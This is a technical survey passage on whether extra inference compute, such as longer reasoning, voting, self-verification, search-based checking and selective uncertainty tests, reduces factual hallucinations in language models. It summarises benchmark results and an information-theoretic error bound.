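If these loops fail because the model judges poorly, training it to judge should help. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning both to solve problems and to verify its solutions. Its verdicts can then be used to weight a vote among samples. The method groups the samples by final answer and multiplies each answer's vote count by the average of the model's verdicts on it, where 1 means correct and 0 means incorrect. An answer with four votes and three approvals therefore beats one with five votes and one approval. A smoothing term keeps a few verdicts from deciding the result alone.

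Mirzaei also cites *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (2025), in which Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that a trained self-verifier beat majority voting at 7B. Mirzaei's untrained models only matched majority voting at that size. Mirzaei concludes that the benefit probably comes from the training rather than from verification itself. This is plausible, but the two studies used different models and set-ups, so comparing them doesn't test it directly.

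There is less evidence on factual questions. VeriFY trained a model to check its answers, and this mostly turned errors into refusals. Gekhman and colleagues trained a classifier that did find more correct answers, but only by choosing among a very large set of samples.

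## Does longer reasoning reduce factual errors, and what sets the limit?

A reasoning model drafts, checks and revises its answer within one long chain of thought, which the user often can't see. An effort setting or token budget usually controls the length of the chain, and therefore how much compute the model uses. Delay grows roughly in proportion to that length. On factual questions, the first few hundred tokens of reasoning can raise accuracy substantially. Further reasoning adds few correct answers and, in several models, many wrong ones.

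### The first few hundred tokens

Zhao and colleagues, who ran the voting tests on reasoning models, also compared six models with reasoning turned off and with a short reasoning chain. Reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, but they produced almost no reasoning tokens at minimal effort. Each cell below shows the result without reasoning, then with it. Token counts are averages for SimpleQA.

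| Model | Reasoning tokens | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: wrong | FRAMES: correct | FRAMES: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 477 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 14.6% → 64.9% | 10.4% → 15.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 296 | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 22.0% → 47.1% | 61.9% → 30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 16.9% → 32.8% | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 534 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 50.4% → 52.8% | 42.0% → 37.1% |
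| Qwen3-8B | 618 | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 8.3% → 17.0% | 64.3% → 37.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 469 | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 8.6% → 18.3% | 37.0% → 34.1% |

With reasoning, GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA doubled and its hallucination ratio fell. It attempted more questions (56%, up from 45%) and got a much larger share of those attempts right (74%, up from 45%). Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose by almost ten points, mainly because it declined fewer questions. The share of its attempts that were right rose only from 30% to 32%, so it gave more wrong answers as well as more correct ones.

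Longer reasoning did not help the two Qwen models answer more SimpleQA questions correctly. Qwen3-8B's wrong answers fell by 47 percentage points because it declined to answer 67% of the questions instead of 19%. But both models roughly doubled their accuracy on FRAMES, where a question often requires several facts in sequence.

Even a short chain of reasoning greatly increases the number of tokens a model generates. If the visible answer takes 20 tokens, GPT-5's 477 reasoning tokens bring the total to about 25 times that number. But reasoning improves accuracy on SimpleQA so much that each additional correct answer takes only about 2,200 reasoning tokens. For GPT-5 mini, the figure is about 4,200, compared with roughly 118,000 when the extra compute goes into five votes.

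### Eight times as much reasoning

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models closed-book on SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric and FRAMES. Six of the models have an effort setting, and three accept a budget of reasoning tokens. For the other five, the researchers used budget forcing. Each time a model reached the end of its reasoning, they added "Wait" to make it continue, up to 12 times.

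At high effort, OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three question sets. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two points while its reasoning nearly tripled in length. Under budget forcing, accuracy fluctuated without a trend. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort. High effort more than doubled their reasoning tokens again but brought no further gain.

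The two Gemini 2.5 models improved for longer. Both gained more than six points on SimpleQA as their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because 256 tokens were often too few for them to finish reasoning. Raising the budget to 2,048 didn't help further.

As the models reasoned for longer, the hallucination ratio changed much more than accuracy did. The table shows the changes on SimpleQA in percentage points.

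| Model | Reasoning | Change in hallucination ratio |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Over 8 times as long | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | About 300 to 3,300 tokens | More than +15 |
| o3-mini | Over 8 times as long | +12 |
| GPT-5 | Over 8 times as long | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Budget of 256 to 2,048 tokens | More than +5 |
| Grok-3 mini | Low to high effort | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | About 530 to 1,580 tokens | More than −12 |

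GPT-5 mini got 40.6% of the questions wrong at low effort and more than 55% wrong at high effort. A vote among 15 of its low-effort answers lowers the hallucination ratio by about eight points and takes only somewhat more tokens than one high-effort answer.

GPT-5 also did worse at high effort if errors are penalized. Its F-score on SimpleQA, which combines accuracy with the share of attempts that are correct, stayed near 52% while its reasoning grew tenfold. Given the nine-point rise in wrong answers, this implies that accuracy rose by only two or three points, to about 44%. High effort added roughly three wrong answers for each additional right one. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, the score fell from 0.27 to about 0.20 per question.

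These results also hold without the instruction to answer only when sure. Zhao and colleagues tested four models without it, and longer reasoning didn't consistently improve any of them. Qwen3-8B got more than 90% of the SimpleQA questions wrong, and o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each got more than 70% wrong. Results were similar on SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned version of the test, except that longer reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash more accurate.

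### Attempting more questions, or fewer

Zhao and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same question at two reasoning lengths to find out where the new errors came from. Longer reasoning mostly turned refusals into wrong answers, and only rarely turned right answers into wrong ones. When gpt-oss-20b moved from low to high effort, 95.0% of its new errors on SimpleQA were on questions it had previously declined, and the share was above 85% on the other two sets.

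The same comparison shows that Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B made fewer errors mostly because they declined more questions, as most models do with voting. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini got wrong at low effort but not at high effort, it declined 93.1% at high effort. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the figure was 88.8%.

Longer reasoning corrected errors most clearly for Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES. When its budget rose from 256 to 512 tokens, 71.5% of the answers that stopped being wrong became correct. One question was who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, the model worked out the new birth year, 1958, ran out of budget and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it also worked out the year she would have turned ten, 1968, and correctly answered Harold Wilson. The smaller budget had kept it from finishing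 a calculation, which is a different problem from failing to recall an obscure fact.

Zhao and colleagues do not determine why some models answer more often after longer reasoning and others less often. A developer therefore can't assume that raising the effort setting will make a model abstain more often, and would have to measure its abstention rate at each level.

### Invented details that support a guess

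The reasoning text suggests one way a refusal becomes a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a question about when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence association. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b went through 2011, 2012 and 2014, then declined to answer. At high effort, it went through several years and returned repeatedly to 2005. Its reasoning text included the claims that his CV "maybe lists" the award under that year and that it recalled seeing his name in the association's list for 2005, although it had no access to either document. It answered 2005, but the correct year is 1993.

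Near the start of the chain, the model had already made up a date, writing that the association named its first fellows in 2001. It never tried an earlier year, so it could not reach the right answer.

The researchers compare this pattern to confirmation bias, in which people look for support for what they already believe. They also measured where the wrong final answer first appears in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. On SimpleQA, it was 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort, which they describe as earlier. But the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long. If a low-effort chain has 100 tokens and a high-effort one has 800, these positions are about token 46 and token 138. At high effort, the model therefore spent a larger part of the chain writing about its guess after making it, but made the guess no sooner.

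*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that invented details do harm, from a much larger set of chains. It sampled 100 chains per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash and had the same model check every fact in them with web search. On SimpleQA Verified, chains with only true facts led to a correct answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

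Much of that difference probably arises because hard questions produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared chains for the same question. They plotted the success rate of chains with a false fact against that of chains without one, and the fitted line had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified. If the line passes through zero, a question that the model gets right 50% of the time with true facts would fall to 42% with a false one, a much smaller drop than the overall gap suggests.

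### Effort levels in newer models

Tests of newer models at several effort levels also show little benefit from the highest settings, though few of them measure recall. On AA-Omniscience, a closed-book benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Opus 5 at 61% accuracy at maximum effort and 60% at the next setting down. That comparison covers only the top two settings and doesn't include the number of wrong answers.

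The hallucination rate on the same benchmark isn't comparable with the hallucination ratio. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines the rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. If a model answers 61% of questions correctly and 10% wrongly, and declines the other 29%, its hallucination ratio is 10%, but its hallucination rate is 10 out of 39, or about 26%.

The only evidence here on Claude Opus 4.6 is second-hand. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic's report on the model found that higher effort can help but often turns "I don't know" into a wrong answer. This matches what happened to OpenAI's models on SimpleQA.

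*HalluWorld* (2026) covers more reasoning settings, but it checks models' statements against a simulated grid world, so it doesn't test recall of facts from training. GPT-5.5 made false statements 4.8% of the time with reasoning off, 5.0% at low and medium effort, and 4.8% at high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at maximum effort. Its errors about cause and effect rose from 19.7% to 27.1%, while most other kinds hardly changed.

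*HalluHard* (2026) found that in long conversations about legal cases, reasoning models hallucinated less than models without reasoning, but raising the reasoning effort further didn't consistently reduce hallucinations. Models that reasoned more also tended to write longer and more detailed answers, and each added detail could be wrong.

*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that don't exist. Reasoning models generally hallucinated more on it than other models, but gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. On SimpleQA, by contrast, its errors had risen steeply by high effort. The token limit may have affected the PhantomBench result, because the model often reached it before finishing at medium and high effort. It is also easier to conclude that something doesn't exist than to recall an obscure date.

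### Why a little reasoning helps recall

Most SimpleQA questions need no calculation or intermediate steps, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified ask for a single fact. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more on the remaining questions than on these, and they identified two effects that help on simple questions.

Some of the gain from reasoning comes from the extra computation alone. In one experiment, researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original chain, and then had the model answer. On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler. On EntityQuestions, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. A model does a fixed amount of computation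 for each token, so additional tokens give it more chances to refine its prediction before answering.

Ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets. For a single answer, meaningless filler text therefore produced roughly three-quarters or more of the gain from ordinary reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily up to 16,384.

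The other effect depends on the content of the reasoning. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning, but listing the first nine kings led it to the right one. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of the same length. A short list of facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, measured by how often a correct answer appears at least once among many samples.

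This suggests choosing reasoning chains by the facts they contain. In a simulation, keeping only chains whose facts were all true raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified. But the check used web search, and a system that can search could look up the answer directly. Telling the model to reason takes less compute. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) added "think step-by-step" to the prompt, which raised gpt-oss-20b's recall by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions.

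Reasoning can help in these ways only if the model has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether a model had stored a fact separately from whether it knew it, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as known if, without the passage, the model answered four differently worded questions about it correctly more than half the time. Two of the four questions were reversed, for example "Which band first played at this club?" instead of "Where did this band first play?"

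The GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't otherwise recall, and at most about 20% of those they hadn't stored. Reasoning also helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20.1 points for facts from rarely visited pages and 11.3 points for facts from popular ones.

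The passage may give clues that help a model guess, so some facts counted as stored may not actually be stored. SimpleQA's questions are also probably more obscure than typical Wikipedia facts, because its writers selected for questions that models got wrong. The share of SimpleQA answers that models have stored could therefore be well below 95%.

### The information limit

No amount of computation can recover a fact if the model holds no information about it. Zhao and colleagues state this as a theorem about what they call arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday. For these facts, the correct answer is equally likely to be any of m options, and the answers to other questions give no clue to it.

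Let A be the correct answer, P the trained model, T everything that a method gets the model to write, and R the final response. The mutual information I(A; R) measures how much knowing R reduces the uncertainty about A. It is zero if the response gives no clue to the correct answer. For any method that uses only the model's own outputs,

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; P)

The final response can't contain more information about the correct answer than the text it came from, and that text can't contain more than the model does. This can be proved because the method chooses each prompt based on the question and earlier outputs, and the model's reply depends only on the prompt and what the model learned in training. The correct answer can't influence the process by any other route.

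The theorem covers longer reasoning, voting, self-critique loops, chain-of-verification without search, and methods that use the model's token probabilities. The same argument extends to layer contrast if P stands for the model's weights, because the early layers are part of the same trained model.

A standard result known as Fano's inequality turns the theorem into a minimum error rate:

error ≥ 1 − (I(A; P) + log 2) / log m

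If the model has stored nothing about a birthday with 365 options, I(A; P) = 0 and the bound is 1 − log 2 / log 365. With natural logarithms, this is 1 − 0.693/5.900, or about 88%. Random guessing is wrong 99.7% of the time, so the bound is correct but loose. It is loose because the derivation uses the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a response is right, log 2, although a guess at a birthday is almost certainly wrong. The table gives the bound for other cases, assuming months of equal length.

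| Question | What the model has stored | Options | Fano bound on error | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Nothing | 2 | 0% | 50% |
| Month of birth | Nothing | 12 | 72% | 92% |
| Birthday | Nothing | 365 | 88% | 99.7% |
| Birthday | The month | 365 | 46% | 97% |

The bound is useless for yes/no questions and weakens quickly once the model has partial information. It is useful because it shows that a limit exists, but it isn't a realistic forecast of a model's error rate.

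The theorem also counts refusals as errors, so a model can still reduce its false answers by abstaining, and one that always declines gives none. If the model has stored nothing about the birthday, the share of questions it answers wrongly must be at least the share it attempts minus about 12 percentage points. A model that attempts 80% of such questions therefore gets at least 68% of all such questions wrong. The theorem doesn't determine how often a model will attempt to answer, but in the experiments, more reasoning made several models attempt more questions.

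The theorem also does not limit recall of facts the model has stored. For these, I(A; P) is large and the bound allows high accuracy, so GPT-5 could double its SimpleQA score without contradicting the theorem. Questions that require reasoning over stored facts, as many in FRAMES do, can also benefit from more computation.

The theorem therefore explains the flattening only if most of the remaining questions concern facts the model never stored. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a modest amount of reasoning recovers most of what is available and that the rest is missing or only weakly present. The Qwen3 results on SimpleQA fit this explanation, since reasoning added no correct answers. The explanation is less certain for the strongest models. Calderon and colleagues found that even with reasoning, these models failed to recall about one in nine Wikipedia facts, nearly all of which they had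 stored. The study used each model's default reasoning, so its results don't show whether a longer chain would recover more of these facts.

### Adding a search tool

The limit changes when a model can search documents, because they give it new information about the answer. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, where each answer must meet several conditions and the model can search a fixed collection of documents.

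With the search tool, more compute raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered the hallucination ratio from 16.6% to 8.0%. The model declined to answer about as often as before (42% and 39%), so the improvement came from better answers, not more refusals. Without the tool, the same model had no new information to draw on, and using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left its accuracy unchanged and raised its hallucination ratio by more than ten points.

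Search also makes checking more useful. *FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method like chain-of-verification, but one that checks against documents instead of the model's memory.

1. The model splits the question into separate conditions that a correct answer must meet, about 13 for a BrowseComp-Plus question and three or four for the other tests.
2. It searches and proposes an answer.
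3. It searches again and labels each condition as supported, not found or contradicted.
4. It scores the answer by the share of conditions that are supported. If all of them are, it stops. Otherwise it tries again, up to a set number of times, and returns the answer with the highest score.

The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on 564 questions from four search benchmarks. All methods except the first use up to four search runs. Prices include tokens and search fees, and the last column divides the additional price by the gain in accuracy.

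| Method | Accuracy | Price per question | Price multiplier | Price per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 59.2% | $0.11 | 1 | |
| Majority vote | 60.1% | $0.41 | 3.7 | About $33 |
| Vote weighted by the model's stated confidence | 65.6% | $0.41 | 3.7 | $4.70 |
| Answer with the highest stated confidence | 65.8% | $0.41 | 3.7 | $4.50 |
| Model combines the four answers | 66.3% | $0.48 | 4.4 | $5.20 |
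| One overall check per answer | 64.7% | $0.59 | 5.4 | $8.70 |
| FineVerify | 67.4% | $0.45 | 4.1 | $4.10 |

A majority vote barely helped, because the runs often found different wrong answers and rarely repeated the right one. Picking the answer the model said it was most confident in gained 6.6 points without any checking, compared with 8.2 for FineVerify. The 1.6-point difference amounts to nine questions, too few to be sure that separate checks work better than stated confidence. With Gemini 3 Flash, FineVerify scored 76.9%, and having the model combine the answers scored 76.8%.

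FineVerify costs little more than the four runs alone because it can stop early and doesn't check the same answer twice. On GAIA-Search, where questions have fewer conditions, it cost $0.24 per question, less than the $0.28 for four runs.

Accuracy depends heavily on how the score treats missing evidence. When the researchers counted "not found" as support, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, barely above the 49.5% for a single run. In a small sample, wrong answers from GPT-5 mini met 43% of their conditions, and wrong answers from Gemini 3 Flash met 81%.

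On BrowseComp-Plus, FineVerify's accuracy rose from 49.5% with one run to 60.5% with four, 67.5% with 12 and 70.0% with 16, while majority voting stayed almost flat. The first three additional runs added an average of nearly four points each, and the last four added about 0.6 each. With 12 runs, GPT-5 mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5 did in the researchers' test.

When at least one of the sampled answers on this benchmark was right, FineVerify selected a right one 99.2% of the time, so nearly all of the remaining errors were on questions where no run had found the answer. On DeepSearchQA, which uses the live web, the figure was 89.0%, partly because web pages vary in quality and some evidence is visible only after clicking through a page.

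FineVerify's developers ran these tests themselves, and only on questions with short answers. They also corrected ten faulty BrowseComp-Plus questions that FineVerify had helped them find, which could have favoured their method. On a separate set of 150 uncorrected questions, FineVerify raised accuracy from 53.3% to 64.0%, about the same gain as before. The method with one overall check reached 63.3% on that set, just one question fewer.

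## Can the extra compute be spent only on doubtful answers?

Most of the methods above use the same extra compute on every question, including those the model would have answered correctly anyway. A developer can instead test each answer first and apply the method only to the doubtful ones. This can save most of the extra compute if the test itself uses little. But the more accurate tests also need several samples, and they tend to miss errors that the model repeats across samples.

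### The expected multiplier

Let k be the full method's compute multiplier, g the cost of the test as a fraction of one ordinary answer, and q the share of answers that the test flags. The expected multiplier is

M = 1 + g + q(k − 1)

Every question takes the compute of one ordinary answer and one test, and each flagged question takes that of another k − 1 answers. If the test uses 5% as much compute as an answer, 20% of answers are flagged and the full method has a multiplier of 10, then M = 1 + 0.05 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.85. The formula applies only if the full method can reuse the ordinary answer as a draft or a vote. If it has to start again, the last term becomes qk and M rises to 3.05.

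The table shows M for four tests in front of the same method.

| Test | g | 20% flagged | 50% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost free | 0 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| One short check | 0.05 | 2.85 | 5.55 |
| Two extra samples | 2 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Ten extra samples | 10 | 12.8 | 15.5 |

The last test uses more compute than running the full method on every question. A test saves compute only if g is less than (1 − q)(k − 1), which is 7.2 when 20% of answers are flagged and 4.5 when 50% are.

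### What a missed error costs

Suppose the full method, applied to 1,000 questions, would correct 60 wrong answers and spoil 20 right ones, a net gain of 40. A test flags 200 of the questions, including 42 of the 60 correctable errors and 5 of the 20 answers that the method would spoil. Applying the method only to those 200 questions gives a net gain of 37 with about a fifth of the extra compute. If the test caught only 30 of the correctable errors and still flagged the same 5 right answers, the gain would be 25. Flagging 200 questions at random would give a gain of only about 8.

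Researchers usually measure such tests by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect test scores 100%. A test that scores 80% can still miss many errors. If 30% of answers are wrong and the doubt scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, flagging the most doubtful 20% of answers catches only about 45% of the errors. Catching 80% of the errors requires flagging about half of all answers, which raises M in the first example from 2.85 to about 5.5.

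Many tests for doubtful answers sample several answers and look for disagreement. Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, note that these tests can't detect an error when the model is confident and wrong. Missing a unanimous error makes no difference if the extra compute would have gone to voting, which would have returned the same wrong answer, but a search or a different model might have corrected it.

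Samples can also disagree without any of them being false. Valentin and colleagues give the example of a request for a lunch recipe, where one sample describes a soup and another a salad. On open-ended requests like this, the test would flag many good answers and increase q.

### Disagreement among samples

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) tested this idea on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, most of them about people. Annotators found errors in 73.0% of the 1,908 sentences. For each passage, GPT-3 generated 20 more samples from the same prompt. In the most accurate version of the test, a language model compares each sentence with each sample and outputs "yes" if the sample supports the sentence or "no" if it doesn't. The share of "no" answers is the sentence's doubt score.

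The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are false, averaged over all thresholds. The last column covers the harder task of finding entirely invented sentences in passages that are not entirely invented.

| Test | Extra samples | Any false sentence | Invented sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 0 | 83.2 | 38.9 |
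| GPT-3's least likely token | 0 | 87.5 | 35.9 |
| Rarest word across the samples | 20 | 85.6 | 41.0 |
| Small model that detects contradictions | 20 | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| Language model compares each sentence | 20 | 93.4 | 53.2 |

Using token probabilities takes almost no extra compute where the provider supplies them. On the easier task, they achieve about 70% of the best test's improvement over chance, but they do much worse on the harder task.

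The best version of SelfCheckGPT also takes a lot of compute. An average passage has eight sentences, so comparing each with 20 samples takes 160 calls, in addition to generating the samples. Each sample has about 185 tokens, so the model reads about 30,000 tokens to check a 185-token passage. With four samples instead of 20, the correlation between the test's passage scores and human ratings falls only from 0.78 to 0.76. The test would then need only 32 short calls after generating the four samples. Manakul and colleagues suggest the small contradiction model as the most practical choice. SelfCheckGPT detects errors but doesn't correct them.

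Semantic entropy measures disagreement between short answers. As Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) explain in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, the model typically samples ten answers, and a smaller model groups those that imply each other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as the same answer. If p_c is the share of samples in group c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Ten matching answers give an entropy of 0, a 6-3-1 split gives 0.90, and ten different answers give 2.30. Ten repetitions of the same wrong name also give 0, so the error passes the test.

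*Decoding Memories* compared the two tests on four sets of questions, using two 7-billion-parameter models. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 77% to 86%, and SelfCheckGPT 61% to 75%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table above, which measure something else on longer texts. Semantic entropy can detect errors but not correct them.

### A probe that needs one pass

Kossen and colleagues estimate that sampling-based tests use 5 to 10 times as much compute as an ordinary answer. They propose replacing the samples with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the numbers inside one of the model's layers as input. They train it without needing to know the correct answers, by sampling ten answers to each training question, labeling the semantic entropy as high or low, and fitting the classifier to predict that label.

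Once trained, the probe needs no extra samples. In a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, it takes about 4,096 multiplications, compared with billions for generating one token, so g is practically zero. The probe can also run before the model starts to answer, with slightly lower accuracy. A flagged question can then go straight to the compute-heavy method, so the formula for M holds even if that method can't reuse an ordinary answer.

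The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high with an AUROC of 70% to 95%, but that figure doesn't measure how well they detect wrong answers. On that task, they did nearly as well as the ten-sample tests. On question sets absent from the training data, the entropy probes beat probes trained directly on right and wrong answers by 8 to 11 AUROC points for short answers and 2 to 6 for one-sentence answers. On familiar question sets, the two kinds of probe did about equally well. Performance on unfamiliar questions probably matters more in practice, because users rarely ask questions that resemble the training set.

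One experiment suggests that the probe responds to the model's uncertainty and not just to the wording of the question. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated chance of high entropy fell too, though its training included no such passages. But because the probe approximates semantic entropy, it probably also misses errors that the model makes consistently. The probe requires access to the model's layers, so customers of closed models can't use it.

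### Cheaper ways to sample

Valentin and colleagues reduce the number of samples by combining them with signals that each take only one call. One of these is P(True), which asks a model whether the answer is correct and measures the probability it gives to "True" rather than "False". Such a probability can still rank answers by how doubtful they are when the model would label nearly all of them correct, as GPT-4 did on HotpotQA. For any limit on the number of calls, the researchers try every combination of signals that stays within it and keep the one that best predicts errors in a labelled set.

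The table shows how often each test correctly labelled Mistral 7B's answers to TriviaQA questions as right or wrong. The first row is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Test | Calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 0 | 68.9% |
| P(True) | 1 | 74.9% |
| Best combination for three calls | 3 | 75.4% |
| Best combination for five calls | 5 | 80.1% |
| SelfCheckGPT, ten samples | 10 | 80.1% |
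| All ten signals combined | More than 10 | 85.9% |

Five well-chosen calls performed as well as SelfCheckGPT's ten. In another test, with answers from the larger Mixtral model, three calls performed as well as nine. These savings depend on labelled examples, and the researchers used 80% of their data to adjust the scores. Like the tests it combines, this method only detects errors.

*Decoding Memories* keeps the same number of samples but avoids repeating computation. Sampled answers to the same question often begin identically, for example with "The capital of Brazil is". The model's next-token probabilities depend only on the preceding text, so the software can store and reuse them until a new sample diverges. The full method also makes sampling less random for unimportant words and tokens the model is confident about, so more of the answers stay identical for longer.

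This made sampling 1.9 to 2.8 times as fast. On TriviaQA, Llama 2 7B's running time fell from 1,778 to 627 seconds. Average AUROC across the tests fell by at most half a point. If ten samples normally take ten times as long as one answer, they would still take 3.6 to 5.3 times as long with this method. Storing the earlier samples also takes more memory. This method, too, detects errors but leaves the answers unchanged.

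### A second model for the uncertain range

*Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) estimated how accurately disagreement among a model's samples could at best predict its errors, by training a neural network on the full pattern of agreement. The best existing tests of disagreement came close to this estimated limit, so a better formula for measuring disagreement would add little. Comparing the samples with those of a second model raised the estimated limit, even when the second model was weaker.

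Their two-stage method uses the second model selectively.

1. The first model samples ten answers to every question, and a smaller model measures how much they disagree.
2. If disagreement is low, the method accepts the answer. If it is high, the method labels the answer false.
3. In between, a second model samples ten answers of its own. The method accepts the first model's answer only if the two sets agree well enough.

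Calling Llama 3 70B as the second model could raise AUROC by about 10 points on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 7 on Natural Questions. The next table shows the share of questions that had to go to the second model to keep most of that gain.

| Questions | To keep 70% of the gain | To keep 90% | To keep 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 48.5% | 83.0% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 43.0% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 39.5% | 65.0% | 72.0% |

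Keeping 95% of the gain therefore saves 13.5% to 28% of the calls to the second model. The overall saving is smaller because every question still needs the first ten samples. If the first model has 7 billion parameters, the second model's ten samples take about as much compute as 100 ordinary answers. On TriviaQA, the total would fall from 111 times the compute of an ordinary answer to about 90 times. If both models are the same size, it would fall from 21 times to about 19.

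A second model is especially useful for exposing errors that the first model repeats, but the method accepts an answer without calling the second model when the first model's samples agree. This may be why the method needs so many calls, though Xue and colleagues don't test this explanation. Their method detects errors and doesn't supply better answers, although a developer could use its verdict to decide when to abstain.

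### Stopping when the samples agree

If the expensive method already samples several answers, those samples can be used to test whether an answer is doubtful. In a vote among 15 samples, sampling can stop once eight match, because the other seven can't change the result. If the samples always agree, this cuts the number from 15 to eight.

Stopping after three matching answers saves more but can change the outcome. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The first three samples agree 28% of the time, and when they do, they are right 77% of the time, compared with 79% for a full vote of 15. Early stopping saves compute, but it requires the samples to run one after another or in small groups, which could increase the delay if the hardware could run all 15 at once.

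*Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Fact Checking with Large Language Models* (Prakash, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Delft, applied early stopping to a different task. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model classifies a claim as true, false or disputed, using retrieved evidence. In the full method, it writes 15 explanations, each with a verdict. A second model, trained to score these explanations, rates each one, and the system returns the verdict with the highest score.

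The adaptive version scores each explanation as it arrives. After three explanations, it stops if the best score for one verdict is at least 0.15 above the best score for any other. If every explanation reaches the same verdict, it stops after five. Otherwise it continues up to 15. The F-score below is the average for the three verdicts. The delay for one answer is calculated from the time it takes to write 15 explanations.

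| Claims | Method | Explanations | Delay per claim | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuanTemp (2,495 claims) | One answer | 1 | About 1.1 s | 39.9 |
| QuanTemp | Full method | 15 | 28.4 s | 51.5 |
| QuanTemp | Adaptive | 9.2 | 16.5 s | 49.4 |
| ClaimDecomp (200 claims) | One answer | 1 | About 0.9 s | 40.1 |
| ClaimDecomp | Full method | 15 | 25.4 s | 41.3 |
| ClaimDecomp | Adaptive | 7.2 | 14.3 s | 41.9 |

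Adaptive stopping cut delay by 42.0% on QuanTemp and 43.7% on ClaimDecomp. Estimated cost fell by about the same percentages, because Prakash calculates it from running time at a fixed power use and electricity price. On QuanTemp, adaptive stopping kept about four-fifths of the full method's gain in answer quality over a single answer, but took about 15 times as long as generating one. The gains on ClaimDecomp are too small to mean much with a sample of 200 claims.

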